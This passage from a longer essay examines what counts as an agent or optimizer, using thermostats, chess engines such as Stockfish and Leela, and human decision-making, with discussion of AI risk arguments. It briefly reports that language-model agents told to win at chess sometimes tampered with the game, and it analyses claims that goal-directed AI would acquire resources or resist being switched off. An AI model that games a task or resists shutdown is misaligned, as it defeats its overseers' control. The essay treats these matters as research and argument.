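He also found it useful to talk about thermostats this way at home. When his upstairs became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both were right, and the cause was a stuck valve. He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help whoever fixes it.

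Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, uses the same thermostat to argue against the whole approach. His article attacks the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He accepts that people say things like "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature". He thinks they talk this way because tools extend our own purposes, and that we can't infer anything about the tools from such talk.

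Searle argues that if we take McCarthy literally, a thermostat has beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children do. But the study of the mind, he says, starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He takes any theory that denies this to be false, because these facts are a counterexample to it. He says openly that he is asserting the point without argument.

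He suggests that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he finds it hopeless to look for any of this in a thermostat. He adds that we wanted a science of the mind to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers. It can't do that if thermostats have beliefs too, because then "the mind is everywhere."

McCarthy (1980) calls this a misunderstanding in his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He ascribes beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, as it sometimes is for a thermostat. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. That is a good explanation for someone who understands being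 fooled but not electrical circuits. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need a number system if sets never had more than one member, but leaving out the simplest cases would make the theory worse.

This answers the objection about telephones. Complexity was never McCarthy's test, and he had already noted that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to ascribe beliefs to. But it doesn't answer Searle's complaint about the word "belief". Zero is a number in the same sense as seven, but McCarthy and Searle disagree about whether a thermostat believes things in the same sense as a child. Searle's use of the thermostat as a counterexample has a similar weakness. A counterexample can refute a definition only if both sides agree that the definition should exclude it, and McCarthy doesn't agree that a definition of belief should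 exclude thermostats.

In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) prefers to take mental qualities one at a time and ask when it is useful to ascribe each to a machine, rather than ask whether machines have minds. His reason is practical. If we define a mind as having most of the qualities of a human mind, present machines don't have minds, and the discussion ends before we can use everyday psychology to help us understand them.

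### Dennett's better thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to say what makes such an ascription correct. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. *True Believers* (1981) develops the idea by distinguishing three ways of predicting what something will do.

From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as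 it believes that the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett claims that anything really does have beliefs if we can make many reliable predictions about its behaviour from this stance.

Dennett himself raises an obvious objection to the intentional stance. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. This resembles the trick of saying that a brick maximizes some objective by behaving like a brick. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and made up its beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no predictive power we didn't already have.

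But an engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat either. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this worry to people. Suppose Martians understood us as well as engineers understand thermostats and could predict the stock market by calculating the motion of particles. We might then seem to have beliefs only to observers with our limitations.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every finger movement of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but unless they saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that we can describe only from the intentional stance. We are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. In "True Believers" Dennett argues that two interpretations of a system may occasionally be about equally good,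 and that it is a fact when they are. This is milder than the view people sometimes cite him for, that there is no fact of the matter about what is an agent.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* compares a thermostat set to 65 degrees with an animal looking for food. The animal does this in many ways, in response to different things it senses. No single chemical explanation covers just these behaviours, but "it wants food" does. Such a phrase is much less useful for a single thermostat, because one mechanism explains every click of the switch. It is more useful for McCarthy's whole family of thermostats, which have different mechanisms but behave in much the same way.

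Dennett doesn't think a simple thermostat wants things in nearly as much detail as we do. Even crediting it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we attached its control mechanism to other equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Going by the mechanism alone, we can say only that it wants something to have more or less of some quality. Dennett shows what is missing by improving the thermostat.

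Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that we can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm. Eventually we can't imagine another setting in which it would work, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" when it starts to represent the world.

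His test is easy to confuse with retargetability. The improved thermostat may still have a dial, and turning it from 20 to 23 would redirect the fuel buying and the weather stripping along with the boiler. But we could no longer make it drive a train by reconnecting a few wires. The simple thermostat is easy both to redirect and to rewire. Flint treats being easy to redirect as a possible sign of agency, while Dennett thinks being easy to rewire shows how little content a system's goal has.

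### Tests for agents

Dennett describes agents as moved by reasons, and several researchers at the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere have tried to make this testable by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule they act by, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

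Their first example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter now moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse changes its rule and heads left, the experimenter has evidence that getting the cheese was its reason for going right. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add "mechanism" variables to their diagrams of cause and effect. These stand for the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese, and an arrow shows that a change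 in one of the last two changes the first.

They apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater cools the room instead of heating it. An existing thermostat won't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

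Kenton and colleagues reach the same two verdicts on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, because retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy by itself generally doesn't count, because it is frozen and won't adapt. They acknowledge that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it is important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

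By the same reasoning, a bottle cap and its designer together count as an agent, because the designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. From including the designer, we learn that somebody was pursuing a goal, which may explain why the object suits its purpose so well, but we learn less about what the object will do in new circumstances. Filan wanted to know that about a controller before anyone switched it on, so the verdict on the trained policy alone matters more for him. The word "generally" in that verdict allows for exceptions. A frozen policy could in principle contain a routine that detects when its actions have new effects and responds to them, and such a policy might pass the test without its training process.

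*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, builds on this work but criticizes part of it as arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in the mouse's world only when the diagram includes them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define their own measure of goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, which need no separate class of mechanisms. Their objection also applies to the thermostat, because whether the algorithm finds an agent behind it could depend on how someone chose to draw its designers' decision, even though the thermostat itself stays the same.

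In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition can avoid choices like these. They start from a standard account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

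We could draw the boundary of a thermostat in several places. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own method. Whether it is adaptive depends on what we count as adapting. Its output changes with the temperature, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so we could call it a fixed rule instead.

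The condition about goals has the same problem that the brick and the lectern illustrate. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which one could call its goal. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem, because a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. They need another principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out the uninteresting answers. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

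Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but passengers who want to know when they will arrive have good reason to measure it relative to the ground. Likewise, someone who wants to know how a room will respond to interference has good reason to choose a frame that separates the working thermostat from the broken one. If they turn the dial or hold a candle under the sensor, only the working thermostat will change its output. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power, Dennett's criterion, could serve as a principle for choosing frames, though they consider it an open question which principles are defensible.

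### From having a goal to being dangerous

Kenton and colleagues want to find agents because AI systems that competently pursue goals might be dangerous. Such a system might, for example, acquire resources or protect itself, because doing so helps with almost any goal. But if we say that an AI has goals only because this helps us predict what it does, we haven't shown that it is dangerous in this way. The same reasoning gives goals to a thermostat, and thermostats don't acquire resources or protect themselves. When someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy's thermostat still "believes" that the room is too cold, but it doesn't look for another way to heat the room.

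An argument can equivocate by showing that an AI has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one, then relying on what people do when they have goals. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much more "goal-directed" should mean, but anyone repairing the argument has to name the additional features and show that the AI has them. McCarthy wanted a control system for his own house that would detect whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Dennett's improved thermostat has other features, including several ways to learn about the world and several ways to act on it. If such a device could also work out what might make the room cold, it would have to consider a person about to switch it off. We would learn much more about a system's danger from evidence of abilities like these than from the fact that it has a goal.

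Thermostats are harmless, but that doesn't show that an AI with goals would be. In Dennett's view, a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, but by so much that understanding how a simple system works inside gives us very little basis for understanding a complex one.

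## The chess engine: explicit search, and strong play without it

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Unlike a thermostat, it compares its options before it acts. It searches through moves, scores the positions they lead to, and usually wins, so it meets all three definitions of an optimizer. Chess also has exact rules about who has won, which avoids the argument over what a liver or a thermostat is for.

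The strongest chess engine is Stockfish, whose code anyone can read. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on neural networks. This rating gap of 208 means Stockfish should score about three-quarters of the points in a match between them.

### How Stockfish picks a move

Stockfish lists the legal moves in the current position, typically about 30. For each, it lists the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores the positions it has reached.

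Suppose White has only two moves, and Black has only two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, and a positive score is good for White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | Push a pawn | +0.5 |
| Develop a knight | Castle | +0.3 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | Capture the queen | −8 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | Castle | +1 |

The engine assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Developing the knight is therefore worth +0.3 and taking the pawn is worth −8, so the engine develops the knight. If it had looked only one move ahead, it would have seen a free pawn and taken it. The rule is to take the highest of the lowest scores, and programmers call it minimax:

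max(min(0.5, 0.3), min(−8, 1)) = max(0.3, −8) = 0.3

The engine can reach the same answer with less work. Once it has scored the knight move at +0.3 and found that Black can answer the pawn capture by winning the queen, it doesn't need to examine castling as another reply, because the pawn capture is already worse than the knight move. Skipping such replies is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the result. It saves the most work when the engine examines the strongest replies first. With 30 moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 final positions, but with the best possible ordering, alpha-beta pruning has to score only 1,799 of them. Stockfish also cuts short some lines that merely look unpromising, which saves much more time but occasionally makes it miss a good move.

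This is a search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with moves as the options and the score as the explicit objective. Stockfish can rarely search to the end of the game, so it usually maximizes an estimate rather than the actual result. As Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the estimate comes from a small neural network trained on the scores of an earlier version of Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb.

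### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky observes that if you play against Stockfish or the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, you can be confident that you will lose, but it is much harder to predict your opponent's next move. If you could generally predict Carlsen's moves, you could play as well as he does by making them yourself.

By contrast, you predict the path of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain by following the slope under it from moment to moment until it gets stuck in a pit. You would go wrong if you assumed that the ball was heading for the foot of the mountain and would steer around the pits. Unlike Stockfish, which may give up a rook because this leads to checkmate several moves later, the ball never rolls uphill to avoid a pit.

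We could know Stockfish in more detail than the ball, since we have all of its code and it is hard to measure every bump on a mountain. So the contrast between them doesn't depend on our ignorance of how Stockfish works. This partly answers Filan's worry that a program would stop counting as an optimizer once we could work out its behaviour from the source code. Even though we could calculate Stockfish's next move by hand, we could predict how the game ends with far less work by assuming that Stockfish will win.

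The prediction only works against a weaker opponent, though. If Stockfish plays a copy of itself, knowing that both sides are trying to win doesn't help us much in predicting which one will. Even when the prediction works, we can't infer from it how the winner chooses its moves, because we would make the same prediction about any sufficiently strong player, including one that never looked ahead.

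### A transformer that learned from Stockfish

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues described a neural network that plays strong chess without explicit search, in a paper first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". The network is a transformer, the type that most language models use. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The evaluations produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

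They converted the scores into chances of winning with a standard formula:

chance of winning = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368 × advantage in hundredths of a pawn))

One extra pawn gives White about a 59% chance of winning, while losing the queen in the toy example leaves a 5% chance. Researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict this percentage from a position and a move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without generating the opponent's replies.

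The program reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, on Lichess. It also got the whole sequence of moves right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

"Grandmaster level" may overstate this player's strength. Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that programs may punish the player's occasional blunders more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to say "master". They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

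It is also unclear whether the program plays without search. Stockfish did an enormous amount of searching beforehand, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The network resembles the bottle cap, whose designer had already looked through the options. Unlike the cap, which does one job in one way, the network gives good answers in positions that Stockfish never scored for it.

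Some search also remains when the program plays. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) calls the program's method a depth-one search. The program goes through about 30 possible moves and picks the one that scores best on an objective it represents explicitly, which is all the search definition requires. So the best-known example of chess "without search" is an optimizer under that definition if we apply it to the whole program. To apply it to the network alone, which scores one move at a time, we would have to know what happens inside the network.

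The program plays oddly when it is winning easily. In the training data, every forced checkmate counts as a 100% chance of winning, so the network doesn't learn to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. The program also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake and draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish, which does search, whenever the five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win.

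Deeper search still makes a large difference to playing strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs, their transformer was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711. Leela's network was rated 2292 when it chose moves without search and 2858 when it guided a search.

Search also works better on unfamiliar positions, because Stockfish can apply the same procedure to them as to familiar ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to predict the best move directly. On ordinary puzzles, it chose the move Stockfish ranked best 70.5% of the time. On boards with up to 15 white knights, it still chose a legal move 90.2% of the time, but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. The network had learned a good deal about how pieces move that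 carried over to these boards, but not how to win on them.

### Looking for look-ahead inside Leela

Leela normally combines a network with a search, but the network can also choose a move by itself. It takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. No separate program tries out the moves, so any looking ahead must happen inside the network.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in a chess network with 109 million parameters. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't, since looking ahead should help most in hard positions. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to output the knight move, but if it finds that move by looking ahead, information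 about h4 should already affect its choice.

The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares hold information it uses to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where it preferred a different move. They then copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first. If this made the network less likely to find the right move, the square held information the network was using.

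When they did this to the square where White's *second* move would land, halfway through the network's later layers, the effect was on average enough to lower a 50% probability for the right first move to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential would on average have lowered that 50% only to about 37%.

They also trained a probe, a small model that takes the network's internal numbers as input, to predict the square where White's second move would land. It was right 92% of the time. The probe could have worked out the move itself, so they trained another on a copy of the network with random parameters. That probe was right only 15% of the time, which suggests that the trained network had done most of the computation.

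Jenner and colleagues don't call this search, because they looked at one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network considers alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles that each had two first moves of about equal strength. Interfering with the squares in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the seventh was hard to detect. But Cruz couldn't rule out that the network was only matching sophisticated patterns.

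Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They identified the internal features that most affected each of the two moves the network rated highest. The two sets of features overlapped by only about 7% on average, and the researchers concluded that the network reasons about the moves in parallel. The small overlap is evidence that the network processes the moves separately, but it could do that without comparing where they lead. In the position they studied most closely, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Even a program that looked only one move ahead would have found the checkmate, as long as it checked every legal move.

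Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network will use what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its layers. In thousands of puzzles, the network favoured the right move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. It showed much the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles as in the ones it solved. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

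The network's second output estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, the estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared the estimates for the two resulting positions, as the transformer program does with its predictions, would nearly always have ranked the right move above the network's choice. A single run of the network does not use that comparison to choose a move.

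It remains uncertain whether Leela's network is an optimizer under the search definition. The studies give good evidence that it represents future moves, and some evidence that it considers more than one line of play. None has found an internal objective that the network uses to choose between those lines. The studies also rely heavily on puzzles, which may not represent ordinary play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it became better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points.

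### A table of best moves

In theory, a chess program could do nothing but look up the current position in a table of every possible position and play the best move listed there. Nobody could store such a table for the whole game, though tables of perfect play exist for positions with up to seven pieces.

Under the outcome definition, this program is an optimizer, and a better one than Stockfish. To apply the convergence definition, we can treat the player, the board and the opponent as one system, whose target is the set of positions in which the player has won. If a passer-by removes one of the player's pawns, Stockfish starts calculating from the new position, while the table already has an entry for it. Either program will still win if the new position allows it. But the table isn't an optimizer under the search definition, because looking up one entry doesn't involve comparing options.

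| Player | Outcome definition | Convergence definition | Search definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer program of Ruoss and colleagues | Yes | Yes, though less reliable when far ahead | Yes for the whole program, unknown for the network |
| Leela's network by itself | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Table of best moves | Yes | Yes | No |

Flint's scale of retargetability separates the table from Stockfish, even though his definition includes both. If we reverse the sign of every score, Stockfish's search will look for ways to lose. To make the table play for a loss, we would have to rewrite almost all of its entries. The transformer program falls in between. We could easily make it pick the move with the lowest prediction, but to make it favor keeping both bishops, say, we would need to train it on new scores or add a separate rule.

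Stockfish's flexibility is limited too. Mészáros and colleagues wanted to test Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal is checkmate, so they had to use a modified version of the engine.

The table shows that strong play doesn't logically require search by the player. It is weaker evidence about real AI systems, which can't store an answer for every situation. The transformer program is more relevant because it is a real system that plays well in new positions. But nobody knows how much its network relies on rules of thumb and how much on look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to search internally. The program therefore doesn't prove that a network can play this well without searching.

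### Why Stockfish never cheats

Suppose Stockfish is losing and someone reaches over to unplug the computer. Stockfish will keep comparing legal chess moves. None of those moves would stop the person, and Stockfish represents only the board and a few facts about the game, such as whose turn it is. It also can't distract its opponent or secretly move a piece.

Stockfish will sacrifice almost any piece to win, but it is harmless because its search covers only chess positions and legal moves. A better search or a faster computer would make it harder to beat at chess but no more likely to protect its power supply.

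Some language-model agents have a wider choice of actions than Stockfish, and researchers found in 2025 that agents told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game. These agents also differ from Stockfish in many other ways, so the finding doesn't show that a wider choice of actions would be enough to make a chess engine cheat.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book uses chess programs to explain how a machine can "want" something. A chess program defends its pieces and finds ways around whatever the opponent does, so it behaves as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything.

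This is a good answer to somebody who thinks that a machine can't pursue a goal without having feelings, and it is close to Dennett's view of what it takes to want something. But the table of best moves also "wants" to win in this sense, so we can't tell from the word how a system chooses its actions. We also can't tell how far the want extends, since Stockfish will defend a pawn but do nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer.

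As with the thermostat, having a goal in this sense doesn't show that a machine would resist being switched off. Chess programs also aren't evidence of which objectives an AI would acquire in training, because programmers gave Stockfish the goal of checkmate. The book relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution for that part of its case.

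## The human being: the standard example of an agent

A woman building a house plans, as Stockfish does, when she works out that the walls have to go up before the roof. But she also drives to the site by habit, and when distracted she may end up halfway to the office instead. She changes her mind about the kitchen. During construction, she is also raising children, doing her taxes and arguing about politics. Unlike a chess engine, which doesn't reconsider the goal of checkmate, she sometimes wonders whether she wants a house at all.

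Everyone agrees that a human being is an agent, but it is less clear which human features make her one, and different arguments about AI depend on different features. Planning by itself seems fairly harmless. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that Google Maps plans routes but doesn't try to acquire resources. A critic answered that Google Maps works only within the model of the world that its makers gave it, whereas a system as general as a human builds its own, and any sufficiently good model of the world will show that resources are useful. If the critic is right, the danger comes from combining planning with generality.

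Her changing wants also complicate the convergence definition. While she wants the house, she and the building site form an optimizing system, because she rebuilds a wall if a storm knocks it down. If she decides to move abroad instead, the system stops converging on a house, although nothing has gone wrong with her planning.

### Planning and habit in the same person

Hubinger and colleagues use the human brain as their example of a mesa-optimizer, so it should meet the search definition. But we usually can't tell from a person's choice whether they reached it by search, because planning and habit often lead to the same choice. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices.

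Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

Suppose you choose the symbol that usually leads to pink, but you land on blue and win money there. If you simply repeat whatever was rewarded, you will be more likely to choose the same symbol again. If you plan, you will be *less* likely to, because you now think better of a blue option and the other symbol is the better way to reach it. For example, if the best blue option pays 60% of the time and the best pink option 40%, the chances of winning are

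- "pink" symbol: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
- "blue" symbol: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Psychologists call the first strategy model-free, because it needs no model of how the task works, and the second model-based.

The participants used both strategies. A reward generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but how much depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common route or the rare one. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that values each symbol by a weighted average of the two strategies. The median weights were 61% for the model-free strategy and 39% for the model-based one. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people, the sign of planning was clear in 10, and both were clear in 7.

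These percentages aren't fixed. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that other researchers found the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and that a newer version makes planning more worthwhile. The result shows that people mix the two strategies, but it is much weaker evidence of the proportions they use when more than a little money is at stake.

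Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both strategies, although on the standard account it should have reflected only the model-free one. It reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices also showed more planning. The researchers therefore doubt that the brain has a separate model-free learner. This makes it harder to treat the planning part of a person as the "real" optimizer and the habits as an addition to it.

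Under the search definition, then, people are optimizers some of the time. Requiring an optimizer to choose everything by search would exclude human beings, the standard example. If we include systems that choose only some things by search, we need a threshold for how much search is enough, which the definition doesn't provide.

### Choices that no utility function fits

Arguments about AI often rely on the expected-utility maximizer, a stricter ideal than search. It gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms can be described this way.

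Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes make 45 pairs to choose between. If the preferences never run in a circle, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough to give the choice in every pair. Allowing gambles makes the number of options infinite, but if the axioms hold, ten numbers, one for each outcome, still determine every preference.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate the axioms. You first choose between gambles A and B, then separately between C and D. Each gamble's payoff depends on which of 100 numbered tickets you draw.

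| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D, because a 10% chance of winning is nearly as good as 11% and the prize is five times as large. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $1 million be 1, and that of $5 million be u. Then

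- choosing A over B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u < 1.1
- choosing D over C requires 0.10u > 0.11, so u > 1.1

No number satisfies both. The table shows why the choices conflict. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you choose, so they shouldn't affect the decision. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

One can defend these people by distinguishing outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble you expected to lose. Suppose the first has a utility of −5, and $5 million has a utility of 1.5. Then B is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.99, slightly less than A, while D is worth 0.15 and C only 0.11, so someone who chooses A and D is maximizing expected utility. But if we can split outcomes as finely as we like, we can describe any set of choices as maximizing expected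 utility.

Researchers often describe a misaligned AI as one whose utility function differs from the one humans intended. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this framing and the many objections to its assumptions. If a person's wants don't fit a reasonably simple utility function, there may be no exact function for the AI to match.

### What the existence of humans proves

People sometimes use humans as an existence proof. Humans are physical systems that pursue goals in many domains, so such systems are possible. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on a definition of "agent", because the abilities humans have are possible whatever we call them. But it only shows that something like a human is possible, and humans plan some of the time and give inconsistent answers about lotteries. We have no example of a general intelligence that strictly maximizes a utility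 function.

Introductions to AI risk often go further and say that humans dominate other species because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than us would dominate us. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), argues that this is wrong about where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to what many other people discovered and shared, and to institutions that help people coordinate.

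By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

Grace doesn't find this especially reassuring. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at using our accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But how much power they gain would then depend partly on whether people give them jobs, money and legal rights, which a comparison between one human brain and one machine leaves out.

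### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Grace also questions what people mean when they call AI "goal-directed". We can put the argument she has in mind as follows:

1. People will build goal-directed AI, because it is useful to give a system an objective and have it work out what to do.
2. A goal-directed AI with even a slightly wrong goal will try to control everything.
3. We don't know how to give an AI exactly the right goal.
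4. Therefore, people will build AI that tries to control everything.

The second premise is plausible for many utility maximizers. If an AI cares only about one outcome, anything that affects that outcome is worth controlling. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce and each project might fail without it, they will compete for it.

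The first premise needs much less. A system can be useful if it tends to bring about a result in a range of circumstances, even if it doesn't take every opportunity to do so. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents". She imagines a series of them that begins with a thermostat and continues with one that also controls the windows. A system far along the series funds research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

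Grace thinks this range leaves plenty of room for "weak pseudo-agents", which are useful but less like maximizers than humans are. Such an agent could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and its rules wouldn't lead it to reflect on itself and become more consistent. If maximizers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer something weaker. Grace adds that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

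The argument equivocates if "goal-directed" means "pseudo-agent" in the first premise and "utility maximizer" in the second. Grace says that humans are pseudo-agents at best, because strict maximization would take an impossible amount of computation, but that we are still enough like maximizers to be alarming. The human case therefore shows that a system can be dangerous without being a strict maximizer, though her house-tidying machine suggests that some useful systems may not be dangerous at all.

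### Whether coherence closes the gap

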